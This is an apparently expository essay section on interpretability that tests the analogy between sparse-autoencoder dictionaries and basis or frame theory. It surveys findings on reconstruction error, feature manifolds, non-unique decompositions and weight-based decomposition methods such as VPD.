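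Interest in neurons is growing again. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models to its site. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks without any training or labelled examples. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

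## Where the comparison with function spaces fails

The theory of bases and frames was developed largely for functions and signals, and neural networks often violate its assumptions. When they do, a correct theorem may not support the conclusion an interpreter wants to draw from it. Six assumptions cause problems, and violating each one prevents a different conclusion.

### Convergence and order

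Activation space is finite-dimensional, so every basis of it is a Schauder basis, in any order. Calling the neurons a Schauder basis is therefore correct but uninformative. It doesn't imply that the first few neurons matter most or that the rest add little.

Enlarging the dictionary doesn't make these questions meaningful again. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the frame operator sum to m, so the upper frame bound is at least m/d. Since m/d grows without limit as m increases, an infinite list of unit vectors isn't a frame.

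Researchers usually train each wider SAE from scratch, so it doesn't keep the vectors and coefficients of the narrower one. In the Faber–Schauder system, adding more hats leaves the earlier coefficients unchanged. Reconstruction error falls as SAEs get wider, so a plot of error against width looks like a convergence curve, but it usually compares separately trained SAEs rather than one expansion with more terms added.

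A falling error doesn't mean that the SAE is finding more features, either. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling as the SAEs covered the circle with dozens of latents, each active on a short arc. They then modelled how an SAE would divide its latents among many such features. In the model, the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, an SAE with N latents finds a number of features proportional to

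N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, an SAE with 1,000 times as many latents would find only about 316 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common feature of this kind took up so many of the latents. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early, so the problem may not arise in practice.

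Someone interpreting a trained model is working with a finite layer. Function spaces arise in the limit of ever wider networks. The ghosts that Sonoda and colleagues studied, for example, belong to a layer with a neuron for every possible weight vector. But such a limit describes a sequence of separately trained networks, and neuron 50 in one has no particular connection to neuron 50 in the next.

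### Vectors the data never produce

A basis must represent every vector in the space. An SAE with 40 active latents can exactly reproduce only vectors in certain 40-dimensional slices of activation space, and even a vast number of these slices have zero volume in a 4,096-dimensional space. The SAE would reconstruct most random vectors badly. This is usually fine, because an interpreter cares about the activations that real inputs produce.

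A dictionary that reconstructs activations well on one kind of text may not cover another. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) examined SAEs for residual streams, including one for Llama 3.1 8B that was trained on chat conversations. Inputs unlike the training data needed more active latents and often had larger reconstruction errors. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that the error of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and finds that SAEs trained on web text violate them on code.

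Data that fill only part of the space can also leave the dictionary undetermined. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one line. Let v be a unit vector along the line and u a unit vector perpendicular to it, and take two dictionary vectors at 80 degrees to v, one on each side:

d_1 = 0.17v + 0.98u

d_2 = 0.17v − 0.98u

The u parts cancel when we add the vectors, so v is about 2.88 d_1 + 2.88 d_2. If the dictionary also includes −d_1 and −d_2, a TopK SAE with two active latents can reconstruct every activation on the line perfectly. Another SAE could do the same with a different perpendicular vector in place of u, and its dictionary vectors would be nearly perpendicular to those of the first SAE.

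Neither dictionary contains v, the only direction in the data. If we delete one of the two active latents, the error is 2.88 times as long as the activation. Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the dictionary vectors are directions the network uses. TopK has no ℓ¹ penalty. Such a penalty would discourage this particular solution, since its coefficients add up to 5.76, while v alone would need a coefficient of 1.

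### Thresholded coefficients

Canonical frame coefficients are linear, so the coefficients of a sum are the sums of the coefficients. SAE coefficients don't have this property. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.5 and no bias. If two activations both have a reading of 0.4, their coefficients are both 0, but their sum has a reading of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.8.

An SAE's encoder turns negative readings into zero, which matters when researchers combine activations before decomposing them. For example, they might subtract the average activation on neutral text from the average on angry text, then pass the difference through the encoder. Features that are weaker in angry text will tend to have negative readings, so the output would show which features are stronger in angry text but not which are weaker.

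Thresholds also break the guarantees that come with frame bounds. With a threshold of 0.5, the coefficient jumps from 0 to 0.51 when the reading rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Different vectors always have different frame readings, but two different activations have identical SAE coefficients if all their readings are below the thresholds. A coefficient of zero can therefore mean that a feature is weak rather than absent.

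The linear theory still works for small changes. As long as the same latents stay active, the change in an SAE's coefficients is a linear function of the change in the activation.

### Error that persists

The remainder of a convergent expansion shrinks to zero as we add terms, but the error of an SAE seems to level off as we make it wider. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) built on an earlier finding that the best formula for error as a function of width includes a constant term. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B to study the part of the activations that SAEs leave unexplained, which they call dark matter.

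They fitted a linear map to predict each error vector from the original activation, then tested it on activations it hadn't seen. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It would have explained none if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

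A direction missing from the dictionary would produce an error that can be predicted linearly from the activation. For example, if a dictionary for a three-dimensional space lacks the third axis, the activation (2, 1, 0.5) has the error (0, 0, 0.5). An SAE that made every reconstruction too short would also have a linear error, but that error would point in the same direction as the activation. The predicted errors had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activations, so this shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

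The linear part of an SAE's error resembles the remainder left when we stop an orthonormal expansion after N terms, which is also a linear function of the vector. The part that no linear map predicts differs more from basis theory. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider with about the same number of active latents. In some other layers it fell somewhat.

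Engels and colleagues also computed the coefficients with a better algorithm, which reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They then trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error separately. These left 59% of the variance of the nonlinear part unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, although the difference is small. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so an interpreter can't ignore either.

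Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tried to predict the error from the SAE's coefficients, using a weighted sum of them plus products of pairs. This reduced the error by about 23% in a model with 3 billion parameters. The weighted sum accounted for more than 95% of the improvement, and Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of what the sum captures. Claflin interprets the products, which contributed less than 5%, as evidence that networks encode how concepts combine as well as the concepts themselves.

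Some error would remain even with perfect training, because an ℓ¹ penalty shrinks strong coefficients and removes weak ones. With a penalty weight of α, the best coefficient for a feature weaker than α/2 is zero. If α = 0.4, a feature that never gets stronger than 0.2 stays entirely in the error. The general conditions in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also become looser as the penalty increases, so an optimal dictionary can leave out more. We therefore can't treat the error as the negligible tail of a series, and a feature that no latent represents may still be present in the activations.

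### Circles, curves and roles

An expansion gives each dictionary vector one coefficient. This suits a feature that varies only in strength, but some features have more structure. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months.

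Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are 51.4 degrees apart. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at about 206. Adding three days means turning another 154 degrees, to 360, which is Monday again. The calculation uses the angle, which depends on both coordinates of the plane. We could rotate the axes within the plane without losing information, so neither axis is a feature by itself.

The circle may be only part of how models represent weekdays. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) used prompts that combined a weekday with a time of day. The direction with the most variance accounted for 19.5% of the total and encoded almost only the hour. The next two directions together accounted for 25% and mainly encoded the weekday.

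*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters as a position along a curve, and attention heads twist the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the activations, and also found character sequences that disrupt the count.

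An SAE can reconstruct a curve, but it splits the curve among many latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), individual latents responded to short, overlapping stretches of a curve, such as a range of years, and only the whole group revealed the curve's shape. An interpreter who labels latents one at a time might record "the 1950s" and "the 1960s" as separate features and miss the timeline. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't justify counting each latent as a feature.

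Word order causes a different problem, because a network that represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested an older proposal called the tensor product representation. It pairs each filler, such as a word, with a role, such as subject. It then multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector to get a matrix for each pair, and adds the matrices together.

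For example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Dogs chase cats" gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two sentences now have different matrices.

McCoy and colleagues trained formulas of this kind to imitate the internal vectors of seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the original vectors with the imitations, the models' behaviour stayed largely the same. When they edited the structure to move "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

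A dictionary could have a separate vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject", but 10,000 words and 20 roles would require 200,000 vectors. The formulas also worked for new pairs, such as "scientist" as a subject when the training sentences had used it only in other roles. This suggests that the models combine words and roles systematically, which a list of unrelated vectors would not show. But the researchers had to propose the roles, so other schemes might also fit.

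### One activation with two decompositions

Even if every feature has a direction, activations alone may not be enough to determine which features a network uses. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire, illustrates this with a hypothetical model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace. The directions for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, span the subspace, and each animal's direction is a combination of them. Some later circuits read the animal directions, such as when looking up facts about elephants, while others read the attribute directions, such as when working out whether an animal might trigger someone's allergies.

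Suppose there are only two attributes, small at (1, 0) and furry at (0, 1), and that rabbit is (0.6, 0.8). When the model represents a rabbit, we can describe the activation as 1 × rabbit or as 0.6 × small + 0.8 × furry. Adding the two descriptions gives (1.2, 1.6), twice the actual activation. Halving all the coefficients would correct the sum, but they would no longer be the values the circuits use. A circuit that reads the rabbit direction receives 1 rather than 0.5, and one that reads furriness receives 0.8 rather than 0.4.

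Describing the activations only as animals or only as attributes makes the circuits that use the other description look complicated. If the dictionary contains animals, a circuit that reads size can have connections to all 1,000 of them. If it contains attributes, the elephant circuit has 50 connections. An SAE would probably learn the animals, because it is trained for sparsity and could then describe a rabbit with one latent instead of dozens. Only the later weights show that the network reads both animals and attributes.

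One objection is that if an elephant is just a combination of attributes, only the attributes are real features, and the model couldn't tell an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq concedes only that the model can't represent a rabbit while setting its attributes to arbitrary values. The model can still add a few attribute directions to the rabbit direction, and the circuits that store facts about rabbits will still respond. Bushnaq adds that such circuits would be hard to recognise from a list of attributes, and guesses that cases like this are common because different circuits have little reason to share a dictionary. The guess is plausible, but the example doesn't show how common these cases are in real models.

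Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that, in general, evidence can only narrow the possible explanations to a set it can't distinguish between. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart when someone brings a magnet near. Likewise, a sparse reconstruction shows that a sparse description exists, but not that it is the only one.

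### Decomposing the weights

If the later weights determine which features matter, we can try decomposing the weights instead. The usual approach writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each component reads its input along one vector, v, and writes a multiple of another, u. In the animal example, one component could read the rabbit direction and another the furry direction. These don't conflict, because the components must sum to the weights rather than to the activations.

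*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on any input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this method, under the name VPD, to a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. VPD trains a second network to predict which components are needed for each token, then removes the others, wholly or partly, in many combinations. Some combinations are random, and others come from a search for the most damaging ones.

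Testing combinations of units guards against pairs whose effects cancel, which the usual circuit scores can miss. VPD counts both units in such a pair as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output.

The decomposition used about 10,000 components and needed an average of 205 per token. It showed no sign of feature splitting. Across four runs whose maximum number of components varied eightfold, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders trained for comparison used nearly all the latents they were given.

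Keeping only the needed components raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With a long enough search, Bushnaq and colleagues also found combinations of supposedly unneeded components whose removal changed the output drastically. They suspect that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can combine many tiny interactions that hardly matter in normal use, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They also lack a principled measure of how simple a component is.

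The uniqueness problem also arises here, because a weight matrix has many possible decompositions. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) address this in *Weights Read and Write Features* by pairing each component with a latent in a sparse dictionary of activations. They compared their method with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four examples that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

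| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 22% | 57% |

In Qwen 3 8B, they also removed the components that most affected a chosen feature. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD, since Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a model's layers together. The pairing also brings back part of the original problem, because the shared latents must still reconstruct the activations sparsely. In the animal example, a list of latents that includes both animals and attributes isn't the sparsest one.

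The amount of computation required is another obstacle in large models. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce it by recovering only the components that process chosen inputs, while one large component handles everything else. They tested this on toy models and on transformers trained on ordinary text, including one with four blocks.

### What carries over

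The parts of frame theory that interpreters need most still apply despite these failures, because they depend only on finite-dimensional linear algebra. A dictionary with more vectors than dimensions still requires a rule for choosing the coefficients, regardless of how the encoder works.

Stability also carries over if we consider only the latents that are active together. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between their dictionary vectors. While the same latents stay active, changing the reconstruction by a distance δ changes the coefficients by at most δ/√λ. For example, if λ = 0.04, a change of 0.1 in the reconstruction can change the coefficients by up to 0.5.

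Frame theory describes Bushnaq's example well. Small, furry and rabbit form a redundant frame in the plane, and the activation (0.6, 0.8) has readings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 along them. Later circuits use these readings, which can all be correct at once. They conflict only when we use them as coefficients to rebuild the activation. Multiplying each vector by its reading and adding the results gives (1.2, 1.6), twice the activation, and the dual frame corrects for this double counting. An SAE looks for vectors that rebuild the activation, but to explain what the network does next, we need the vectors along which later layers read it.
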